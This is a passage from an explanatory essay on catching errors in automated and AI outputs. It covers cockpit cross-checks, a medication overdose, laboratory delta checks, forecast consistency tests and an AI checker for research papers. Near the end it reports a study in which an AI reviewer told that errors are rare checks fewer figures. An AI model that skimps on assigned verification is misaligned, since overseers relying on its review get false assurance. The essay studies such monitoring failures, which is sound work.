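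One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues checked the statistics when a repeat of its experiment seemed to overturn its conclusion, and it found an error. People who check only surprising results, as the caseworkers in Douglas County did with risk scores, will miss errors that agree with their expectations. Formal checking avoids this problem if researchers apply it to every proof.

### Why famous cases give no error rate

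Some reported AI results contradict what experts believed. OpenAI has disproved a decades-old belief about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports an AI proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Many researchers had relied on this assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems.

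Other AI results matched experts' expectations. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture which implies that quantum computers have no great advantage on a broad class of problems with random inputs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that an AI has proved it and that most of his colleagues had not believed in such an advantage.

The share of these cases in which experts were wrong depends on which results become famous, and an overturned belief makes a better story than a confirmed one. Companies also choose which problems to try and which results to publish. OpenAI said that each of the ten results it announced in the summer of 2026 cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

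Even a complete list of results would show only how often experts were wrong about mathematics, not how often they wrongly reject an AI's output. Aaronson's colleagues were wrong about the exponent, but someone with a mistaken belief can still accept a proof against it. To measure false rejections, researchers would need to have experts accept or reject a fixed set of outputs on plausibility alone, then check every output, including those the experts accepted. Chandra and colleagues used a fixed set of 50 problems, but they compared answers with worked solutions and reported only that "several" correct answers were first marked wrong.

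## Giving human reviewers explicit checks

Pilots and nurses seldom have time to redo an automated system's calculations, so they have quicker written checks. Investigators and hospital staff have described how those checks failed in three cases.

### A hundred tonnes short at Melbourne

On 20 March 2009 an Emirates Airbus A340 left Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people on board. Before take-off, the pilots used a laptop to calculate how much engine thrust they needed and at what speed to raise the nose. Both depend on the aircraft's weight, which the flight computer gave as 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but he typed 262.9.

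The aircraft accelerated too slowly, and the pilots tried to lift off at too low a speed. The tail struck the runway. The captain applied full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, where it hit a light and several antennas. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), identifies five checks in the airline's procedures that should have caught the typing error.

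| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The captain silently checks what the first officer typed | He started, but was probably distracted |
| The pilots compare the laptop's weight with the flight computer's, aloud | They left it out |
| Both pilots silently compare the weights again | They either left it out or missed the error |
| The first officer reads both weights aloud | He began to misread the wrong one, then "corrected" it to 362.9 |
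| The captain compares two calculations of a speed that depends on weight | He accepted 265 knots, although the laptop had given 225 |

During the fourth check, the first officer also changed the 2 on the flight plan to a 3. He thought he had miscopied the number from the laptop, so he did not check which number the laptop had used.

The fifth was a gross-error check, a quick test for mistakes much larger than ordinary inaccuracy. The laptop calculated the speed from the weight the first officer had typed, and the flight computer calculated it from its own weight figure. If the two speeds differed by 3 knots or more, the crew had to find out why. A pilot can apply this test without knowing what an A340 should weigh, because it only requires comparing the two speeds.

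The speeds differed by 40 knots, but the captain said "yes" after hesitating. The ATSB suggests that he looked at the last digit, where he expected any difference to be. Both speeds ended in 5. The flight plan had no space for the laptop's speed, so he may also have been relying on memory.

Five checks give much less protection if the same distractions can defeat all of them. If each check caught 80% of errors and they failed independently, all five would miss only about one error in 3,000. But if the cockpit were so busy on 2% of departures that none of the checks worked, about one error in 50 would get through. At Melbourne, the captain was checking the laptop while the first officer talked to air traffic control and other people were busy in and around the cockpit.

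The wrong weight did not look implausible either. In the previous two months the crew had flown at weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and they told investigators that take-off figures had become "just numbers". Their prior was too vague to rule out the wrong weight, like that of someone guessing a town's temperature knowing only the month. The first officer did think another of the laptop's results, a temperature used to set the thrust, looked high, but he was distracted before he could look into it.

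A narrower question would have exposed the error. The aircraft weighed 226.6 tonnes without fuel, so a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes left only about 36 tonnes for fuel on a 14-hour flight, when it was carrying about 135. Some pilots routinely do this sum. The first officer of a Boeing 747 that struck its tail at Auckland in 2003 had written the take-off weight as 247,400 kg instead of 347,400 kg. He normally added the fuel to the aircraft's weight without fuel, but that day he either got the sum wrong or didn't do it.

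Finding one error can also distract people from another. At Copenhagen in 1999, a relief pilot noticed that a balance figure for a Boeing 767 looked wrong, and the crew corrected it. Nobody noticed that they had also entered the weight without fuel as the take-off weight. The captain abandoned the take-off after the tail touched the runway.

The ATSB counted 31 cases of wrong take-off figures over 20 years and thinks crews usually catch such errors before they do harm. Caught errors rarely lead to an investigation, so, as with the missile warnings, the reports give no failure rate.

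### Sixty-five children on a flight to Majorca

On 21 July 2020, the crew of a Boeing 737 at Birmingham noticed two discrepancies between the flight plan and their load sheet, which lists the weight on board. The load sheet put the aircraft 1,606 kg below the weight on the flight plan, and it showed 65 children when the flight plan had led them to expect 29. The crew discussed the differences and accepted the load sheet.

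After an airline upgraded its booking system, most of the passengers recorded as children on one flight were women. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" means a girl, so the system gave 38 women with that title a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg, according to AAIB (2021), the report of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The aircraft was 1,244 kg heavier than the load sheet showed. This made little difference because the take-off speeds were only one knot too low and the thrust was sufficient for the conditions.

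The captain thought the number of children was "high but plausible". He had a reasonable explanation, since passengers had been cancelling and changing trips at short notice because of the pandemic. The child count also seemed to account for three quarters of the weight gap, because an extra 36 children in place of adults would make the aircraft about 1,220 kg lighter. But the child count and the weight came from the same faulty system, so their agreement did not corroborate either one. A cabin crew member could have checked the figure independently by counting the children.

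The crew had been told in writing to expect 29 children, but had no written limit on how far the actual number could differ. The airline did require a new load sheet for last-minute changes of more than 500 kg. The AAIB notes that the error exceeded this limit, but the rule could help only if somebody noticed the error first.

A dispatcher had noticed the fault earlier that month, on the first flight after the upgrade, when a woman was listed as a child. Nobody filed a safety report. The airline had staff correct the titles by hand and asked check-in workers to watch for the problem. The staff correcting titles did not work at weekends, and passengers began checking in online on Monday for the Tuesday flight. The AAIB does not mention any warning to pilots. A pilot who knew of the fault would have had good reason to suspect it when he saw 65 children listed.

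### The 38½ tablets

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy was in a San Francisco hospital for a colonoscopy. He should have received one tablet of the antibiotic Septra, but he swallowed 38½. Several people and two alerts could have prevented this.

1. **The doctor** had to re-enter the order so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one tablet. As Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains, the software kept the unit from the original order, milligrams per kilogram. It therefore multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight.
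2. **An alert** told the doctor that this was an overdose, and she dismissed it. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a US government-funded guide, colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".
3. **The pharmacist** received an alert too and also dismissed it.
4. **A robot** packed the tablets, so no pharmacist had to count them out.
5. **The nurse** thought the dose looked like a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode instead. The scan confirmed the number of tablets.
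6. **The boy** took them. His mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He recovered.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the hospital who wrote a book about the case, attributes the dismissed alerts to the number of unimportant ones staff see, not to carelessness. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, he says the hospital's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts in a typical month and its pharmacists received 160,000, or more than 5,000 a day. Because most such alerts are unimportant, staff learn from experience to dismiss them, including the few that matter.

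Salber concludes that the people involved relied on the computer more than on common sense. This is a little unfair to the nurse, whose common sense told her that the dose was too large. She went wrong in how she followed up that doubt. The barcode system compared the tablets with the order, which was itself wrong, so the scan could not reveal the error. According to GBH (2016), she also wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Like the captain at Birmingham, she thought of an innocent explanation and did not test it.

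*The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) summarises the wider problems that the hospital's own investigation found. The ordering software was too complicated, the pharmacy was busy, and the nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward. The hospital's culture may also have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

A written limit could have made it clear to the nurse whether to question the dose. After an error with the epilepsy drug phenytoin at another hospital, PSNet recommended that the dispensing machine release no more than four vials and prompt any nurse who wanted more to investigate the original order. A misreading or a packing error could not have changed that order. But if the order itself is wrong, as in San Francisco, the nurse has to ask the doctor for the intended dose.

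### Making an estimate first

Researchers have tried several ways to make reviewers better at catching errors. A remedy can raise the number of errors caught merely by making reviewers reject more of everything, so a useful trial needs to report how often they reject both wrong and right outputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers reject 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, as the experts in the EduPanel experiment did. They catch 22 errors and reject 95 good outputs. If a remedy raises both rates by 16 percentage points, they catch 8 more errors but reject 152 more good outputs.

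Reviewers can keep their own estimate from drifting towards the system's by writing it down before they see the output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI tool to help find abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

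In this small study, the estimate made people more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. An estimate may work better when reviewers have an accurate expectation and a rule for using it. The radiologists had no limit beyond which they should stop and investigate.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of forcing people to reflect before they accepted an AI's recommendation. The 199 participants chose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the recommendation, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. People followed wrong recommendations less often with these methods than when they saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people liked the most effective methods least, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

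Making reviewers wait does not reliably help on its own. The four-second delay in the calculator experiments had no detectable effect, perhaps because students could wait without estimating anything. With a ten-second delay per output, someone who reviews 300 outputs a day would also spend 50 minutes waiting.

### Showing what the system used

People adjust a system's output more successfully if they know what information went into it. According to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's and make the mistake of giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks.

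Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A planner knows that the first is about to go on television and expects it to sell 200. She has no special knowledge of the second but has a hunch that it will sell 80. If she always settles halfway between the algorithm's prediction and her own, she predicts 150 and 90. This gives too little weight to the television appearance, which is a real broken-leg cue, and too much to her hunch.

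Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined those inputs. In a further experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to adjust the algorithm's predictions only to account for information it lacked, which reduced error by 34%.

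These gains came from better adjustments rather than more rejection. A list of inputs also takes little time to read, and it would have corrected the belief of some Douglas County caseworkers that the risk score used parents' criminal records. But the experiments tested an algorithm that was working properly, so they do not show whether such a list helps people recognise a gross failure. It would not have helped at Birmingham, where the system used the right kind of information but got it wrong.

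*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking them for a new forecast. In its mathematical models, this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. Intuitively, someone who estimates only the effect of a television appearance the algorithm doesn't know about has fewer chances to make a mistake than someone who makes a whole new forecast.

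A reviewer can follow this advice and still make an estimate first, because the two serve different purposes. She needs a rough estimate of the whole figure to notice that a system has failed badly. Once she has decided that the system is working, she should adjust its output only to account for facts it lacks.

### Telling reviewers how accurate they are

Reviewers who overrate their own judgement reject too many good outputs. Sieck and Arkes (2005) tested whether feedback could correct this overconfidence in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. In the first of three experiments, 114 students played lawyers and predicted whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill person should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real people who had answered a survey, and the students saw five facts about each, such as the juror's age and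 how often they attended religious services.

Some students could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction for each juror. They knew the equation had been right about 77% of the people used to build it, but they looked at its prediction for fewer than half of the jurors and were right 65% of the time. The equation was right about 74% of new cases. Relying only on the best single fact, a juror's view of sex before marriage, they would have been right 70% of the time.

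Some students learned the correct answer after each of the first 120 jurors. This feedback did not make them more accurate or less overconfident about the remaining 60. Afterwards, students with access to the equation estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Those who had received feedback estimated 49%, and those without feedback estimated 61%. The true figure for both groups was about 25%.

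In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes gave students feedback that compared their confidence with their accuracy, but this also failed to reduce overconfidence. An enhanced version of the feedback in the third experiment did reduce it, and students who received that version relied more on the equation and made better predictions.

Showing people their scores reduces false rejections, but it may not reduce missed errors, because a reviewer who has learned to trust a working system will also trust it more when it breaks. Feedback about missed errors would require a set of outputs that somebody has checked in full, including some that reviewers accepted. Building that set takes far more time than showing people their scores.

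Research on fact-checking also suggests that reviewers need to learn about their own accuracy, not just the system's. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people underused confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work this way. Leaving confident cases to the AI saves time, but nobody would then notice if it made a gross error with confidence.

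### Rules for overriding

Many organisations require a reason when someone overrides a system, but people can give one without thinking or ignore the requirement. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of them, and for 37.7% they neither wrote a reason nor picked one from the menu. The planners at the British manufacturers were just as irregular about filling in their notes. These cases show that a text box alone does not produce a usable record, though they cannot show whether the people who did give reasons made better decisions.

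A stricter rule can change decisions a great deal. Penn Medicine describes a trial that randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two warnings about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic that the boy in San Francisco had taken. One was the existing warning from a pharmacist. The other blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

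Strom, Schinnar and colleagues reported in 2010 that clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the blocking alerts, compared with 14% of the ordinary warnings. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Such a block suits errors that are nearly always serious and seldom justified, such as a dose 38 times the normal one.

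Companies could also bar small overrides, since the smaller changes demand planners made to forecasts often did more harm than good. That evidence comes from past records rather than a trial of a ban, and planners might respond to a ban by making larger changes. For example, if the company rejects any change below 10%, a planner who wants to raise a forecast by 5% can enter 10% instead. A ban would save the time planners spend on small changes, but the company would have to watch for a cluster of changes just above the limit.

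### A review sheet for a business report

In this invented example, an AI system has written a quarterly report for a company with 12 bakeries, and the finance manager has to review it before the board sees it. She fills in the second column of the sheet before she opens the report.

| Line | What she writes first | What the AI's report says | Result | What the line rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
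| Expected range | Sales of £2.9m to £3.3m | £3.10m | Pass | Trials, with mixed results |
| Base rate | The last eight new shops took 11 to 26 months to break even | A new shop will break even in 6 months | Fail | One study of planners, otherwise reasoning |
| Units | Deliveries cost about £80,000 for all shops together | £84,000 per shop | Fail | Reasoning |
| Totals | Sales for the 12 shops must add up to the company's sales | The shops add up to £2.84m | Fail | Reasoning |
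| Facts the system lacks | One shop will close for a month of repairs | All shops stay open next quarter | Adjust | Trials |
| Independent source | Bank and card records must be within 2% of reported sales | The records show £3.06m | Pass | Reasoning |
| If a line fails | Hold the report and trace the figure to its source | Three lines failed | Hold | Reasoning |

The reviewer bases her expected range on the last four quarters and on knowing that no shops opened or closed. A range of £1m to £6m would be easier to defend, but it would catch almost no errors. The trials suggest that writing the range first will make her disagree more often, so she should base it on records rather than a feeling.

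**Base rate.** All eight earlier shops took nearly twice as long as the six-month forecast, or longer. The forecast could still be right, so she should ask what is different about this shop. A good answer would be specific, such as a signed contract to supply a hospital next door.

**Units.** At £84,000 per shop, deliveries would cost just over £1m, a third of the company's sales. The £84,000 is probably the total for all the shops. The error resembles the one in San Francisco, where the software treated a total dose as a dose per kilogram. Concrete wording may help her notice it, as it helped the students with the faulty calculator. If she thinks of the cost as "what we pay the van drivers", the sheet should say that.

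The shops' sales add up to £260,000 less than the total. That is about what an average shop sells in a quarter, so the table has probably left one out. The reviewer still has to check for a missing shop, because two smaller errors could produce the same gap.

**Facts the system lacks.** An average shop sells about £86,000 a month, so she lowers next quarter's sales forecast by roughly that amount instead of replacing the whole forecast with her own. To fill in this line, she needs a list of the information the AI system received.

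**Independent source.** The AI system took its sales figure from the company's ledger, while the bank and the card company keep their own records. The two sales figures differ by about 1.3%. A second AI system that read the same ledger would be no better than the barcode scan. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that the value of AI advice in general depends partly on what it adds to the information a person already has.

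If a line fails, the reviewer must find out why the figure is wrong before correcting it, which the first officer at Melbourne did not do. She also may not accept an explanation that nobody has checked, as the captain at Birmingham did. The sheet names someone she can call and a deputy in case that person is busy. She needs access to invoices and shop accounts, just as hotline workers in Allegheny County could look up a family's original records.

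She also records what she found each time a line failed, so she can learn how many of her rejections were right. To find errors that happen to match her expectations, she randomly picks one figure that passed in each report and traces it to its source. If she does this for 50 reports of the same kind and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the figures she passes are wrong.

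## Building plausibility checks into software

A program could run most of the checks on the finance manager's sheet and apply them to thousands of reports instead of one. Hospital laboratories have screened test results this way since the 1970s, and their records show how often such checks find real errors. Developers now use similar methods to monitor the outputs of AI systems.

### Four basic designs

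Suppose a power company's program receives a reading of 3,100 kilowatt-hours for one flat's electricity use last month. The true figure is 310, but the meter reader typed an extra zero. The building has ten flats, and its main meter shows a total of 3,300.

| Design | What the program does | Result | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits | Compares the reading with a stored minimum and maximum, here 0 and 5,000 | Pass | Wrong values inside the range |
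| Comparison with the previous value | Looks up the flat's last reading, which was 300, and flags anything more than double | Flag | Small errors, or a fault that was already there last month |
| Cross-check | Adds up the ten flats, gets 6,090, and compares this with the main meter | Flag | Errors that affect both totals |
| Rule of common sense | Applies a rule that somebody wrote, such as "one flat cannot use more than the whole building" | Pass | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |

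The range limit has to allow for the largest flat the company supplies, so it can miss errors in readings from smaller flats. Comparing the reading with the previous one catches the error because it uses information about this particular flat, but it depends on the previous reading being right. If last month's reading had been ten times too low, the program would flag a correct reading this month.

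A cross-check works only if the two figures come from separate measurements. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a blood analyser that reports nine values but measures only six of them. The analyser calculates the haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, by multiplying the number of red cells by their average size. A program that repeated this multiplication to check the haematocrit would find perfect agreement even if the analyser had miscounted the cells.

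### Delta checks in hospital laboratories

Many laboratories release a result automatically if it passes a set of rules. The Croatian guidelines in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* combine several of the designs. A person must confirm any result so extreme that the patient needs urgent attention, and the rules for common tests should include a delta check, which compares a patient's new result with the previous one. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed the method in 1974 to find samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. It has four steps:

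1. The program finds the patient's last result for the same test, unless it is too old to be useful.
2. It calculates the change, either in the test's own units, as a percentage or as a rate per day.
3. If the change exceeds the limit for that test, the program holds the result.
4. A member of staff looks for an explanation in the patient's record, repeats the test or examines the sample.

In an example from ARUP Laboratories, the program flags a sodium result if it differs by 13 units from one taken in the previous three days. Laboratories can set such limits from their own records. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes between consecutive results. About one in ten ordinary changes falls outside such limits, so the check will flag many results even when nothing is wrong.

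The best tests for detecting mixed-up samples give results that vary little from day to day in one person but differ a good deal between people. *Post-analytical laboratory work* gives the example of average red blood cell size. If this changes sharply overnight, the new sample may well be somebody else's blood.

### How many flags reveal an error

Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, followed up 6,541 flags at 49 laboratories. Several flags could come from one round of testing, so the researchers grouped them into 4,505 episodes.

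| Problem found | Episodes | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Substances in the sample that interfere with the test | 77 | 1.7% |
| Contamination | 62 | 1.4% |
| Clotting | 51 | 1.1% |
| Wrong patient's name on the sample | 12 | 0.3% |
| Fault in the analysis | 5 | 0.1% |
| Other | 27 | 0.6% |
| Total | 234 | 5.2% |

About 19 out of 20 episodes therefore revealed no problem with the test. Many of the flags were still useful, because a doctor may need to know about a sudden change in a patient's blood. In about a third of the episodes, the laboratory attributed the change to the patient's own body.

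The true share of errors may be higher than 5.2%, since staff took no action on some flags. Ford (2015), who reported early results from the same study, writes that staff checked the new sample 36 times as often as the previous one. Yet the previous sample was involved in 24% of the problems they found. In those cases, rejecting the new result could mean rejecting a correct one. Ron Schifman suggested that staff may check old samples less often because they are inconvenient to retrieve.

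The share of flags that reveal a problem also depends on the test. Staff found a problem behind 14% of the potassium flags they investigated, compared with 2.5% of those for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?* (Ovens and Naugler, 2012) simulated mix-ups by randomly swapping some results from about 8,000 hospital patients in Calgary. Yet the best rule for creatinine caught 83% of these swaps, while rules for the other four substances generally caught less than 20%.

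These results are compatible if different tests reveal different faults. Creatinine seems to be good at revealing mix-ups, which are rare, whereas burst red cells or fluid from a drip can change potassium much more often. Sürmeli and colleagues put known mix-ups at about one in 1,000 samples, which is probably an underestimate. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* estimates that drip fluid contaminated about 2% of the series it examined, each made up of three blood counts.

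Ovens and Naugler conclude that at realistic rates of mix-ups, even the best rule's flags would almost all be false. According to JALM Talk, a laboratory medicine podcast, barcodes and automation have made errors much rarer since the 1970s. When errors are rarer, a larger share of flags are false, as with the resident's thermometer rule.

One hospital limited the number of flags staff had to check. Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood…"*, trained a model to compare whole blood counts with earlier ones. Over 22 weeks it ranked 38,187 counts that had already passed the laboratory's usual checks. Each week, staff took the five most suspicious samples and tested their blood group and other red-cell markers for new evidence of whose blood it was. They found 12 mix-ups among 110 samples, or 10.9%.

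Nobody tested the other 38,077 samples, so the number of mix-ups the model missed is unknown. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate that laboratories miss about 3 mix-ups per 1,000 samples. At that rate, this hospital's laboratory would have missed about 120, and the model would have found a tenth of them.

### The Antarctic ozone data

A limit based on past data can flag a correct but unprecedented reading. In a well-known story, NASA's software rejected satellite evidence of the ozone hole over Antarctica, and scientists found that evidence only after British researchers had reported the hole from ground measurements. NASA's *New pole hole* still says that researchers assumed the very low readings were incorrect. But Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two of the NASA scientists involved, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that their team noticed the anomaly within hours of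 processing the data, almost a year before the British paper.

The satellite, Nimbus-7, measured ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back into space. The software converted these measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with altitude. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The software could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them. Gavin Schmidt gives the lower limit as 180 units in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017).

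Theory gave no reason to expect lower values. Scientists predicted that industrial chemicals would reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | The satellite records very low ozone over Antarctica. A British scientist writes to NASA about low readings at Halley Bay, but the letter goes to a centre that does not manage the satellite instruments. |
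| June 1984 | NASA processes the October data after a long backlog, and the software flags a large number of readings. |
| Mid-1984 | The team rules out a fault in the satellite, but published readings from the South Pole are about twice as high. |
| October 1984 | New readings from the South Pole agree with the satellite. |
| December 1984 | The team submits a summary of its results to a conference. |
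| May 1985 | Joseph Farman and two British colleagues publish their discovery in *Nature*. |
| August 1985 | Pawan Bhartia presents the first satellite map of the hole in Prague. |

The software did not delete the flagged readings. Even Farman, who strongly criticized NASA's handling of them, said "at least they didn't delete it" in an interview quoted in a reader comment on Schmidt's article. Farman believed that nobody had been looking at the flags and that NASA learned of the British results in about January 1985. But Schmidt has published the summary from December 1984, which supports the NASA scientists on this point.

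The limit did slow the team down, because it had to extrapolate new profiles for very low ozone from the existing ones before the software could process the readings. But Bhartia and McPeters attribute the delay after June 1984 mainly to the lack of ground data that could confirm the result. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the team had wanted to make sure the hole was real. Like the officers at NORAD, they looked for corroboration, but the published South Pole readings misled them. Those readings were wrong because, according to Schmidt, somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The team had reason to trust that station, while the satellite was well past its planned life of one year.

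A range limit was also poorly suited to detecting the change early. Bhartia and McPeters write that a single reading of 200 units would not have surprised them, because satellites had recorded values of about 200 over Antarctica since 1970. The new finding in the British paper was the decline from year to year, which no limit on individual readings could reveal.

The pattern of flags across places and dates was more informative than any single flag. The flags clustered over Antarctica in spring, while readings elsewhere looked normal, which would be odd if the sensor had failed. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* applies a similar idea in laboratories. Its program calculates the share of recent creatinine results, across all patients, that failed the delta check, and raises an alarm if this share passes its limits at least three times in a row. An alarm indicates that many results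 have changed together, but staff still have to find out whether the instrument is faulty or the patients really are different.

### Testing forecasts for contradictions

Even before the outcome of an event is known, software can test whether an AI system's forecasts about it contradict each other. If a system gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

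In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) checked chess programs, forecasts and legal decisions for contradictions. They found some in all three, although these were rare in ordinary chess positions and easier to find with a deliberate search.

A later study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested ten rules on eight language models. For each rule, another model rewrote existing questions into a set whose answers had to be consistent with one another. The forecasting model then answered each question separately. The table shows four of the rules and how often OpenAI's o1-mini broke them on questions from forecasting websites.

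| Rule | Invented example | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | The chances that a bill passes and that it does not must add up to 100%. | 58% |
| The same question in other words gets the same probability | "Will the bill pass?" and "Will parliament approve the bill?" | 56% |
| If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | The bill cannot be more likely to pass by March than by June. | 27% |
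| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | A 50% chance that the bill passes, and a 40% chance that prices then fall, make a 20% chance of both. | 41% |

No forecaster is perfectly consistent, so the researchers needed a measure of how bad a contradiction is. They treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculated the profit that a clever opponent could guarantee, whatever happened. For the first rule, with p as the forecast for A and q as the forecast for not A, the formula is

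guaranteed profit = −2 × log(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

If p and q add up to 1, the two square roots also add up to 1 and the profit is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, which was the threshold for failing a test. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points away from a total of 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057. The second profit is larger because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters much more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

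More consistent models also tended to forecast better, but this depended on the rule. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error for the rule about A and B together was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. For the simple rule about A and not A, it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues point out that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply do better at both tasks.

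A forecaster who knows nothing can pass many of these tests. For example, someone who answers 50% to every question will never break the first two rules. The researchers also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Consistency is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is right, although a contradiction is strong evidence of an error. The models date from 2024, so the failure rates in the table may not apply to current ones.

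### An AI checker for research papers

Language models can also look for errors that nobody has written a rule for. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second copy removed any it judged not to be mistakes.

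In one paper, an automated checker objected that a dataset could not contain 30 million pairs of texts, because the real number was about 0.3 million. It had no search tool, so it must have known the size from its training. A well-read colleague might make the same kind of plausibility check.

The researchers examined 316 of the checker's flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%), most of them minor mistakes. The 316 flags came from papers in which the checker had already reported at least one serious mistake, so its precision may differ on other papers. To measure how much it missed, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

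### Why rare faults produce mostly false flags

The paper checker does so much better than a delta check partly because the mistakes it looks for are common. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. In the papers that the researchers checked by hand, 53 of its flags were false, or about 0.9 per paper. Suppose it produced false flags at the same rate in a journal where only one paper in ten contained a mistake. It would find 60% of those mistakes, or 0.06 per paper, and only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

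Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered a system that writes a million log entries a day, including ten from each of two attacks. If a detector flags all 20 of these entries and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others, it produces ten false flags a day, and two thirds of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false flags a day, and only 2% of its flags are right. The cause is the same as for the hospital's infection alarm, but attacks are much rarer than infections, so the detector needs a far lower rate of false alarms.

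Testing a check on data with many errors overstates how often its flags will be right when errors are rare. Sürmeli and colleagues trained their detector on pairs of blood samples, about half of which were simulated mix-ups, and about 94% of its flags were right. They calculated that in a hospital where one sample in 200 is a mix-up, only about 17% of its flags would be right if it were set to catch 80% of mix-ups, and about 34% if it were set to catch 50%.

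They warn that staff who see too many false flags may start to ignore the correct ones, as staff did at the hospital in San Francisco. Checking a fixed number of the most suspicious cases, as Farrell and colleagues did, at least keeps the workload manageable.

### A reviewer that expected few errors

Telling an AI reviewer that errors are rare can make it check less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs written by a smaller model. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, and Lijo had put a wrong figure into 30% of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the companies' official statements one line at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups.

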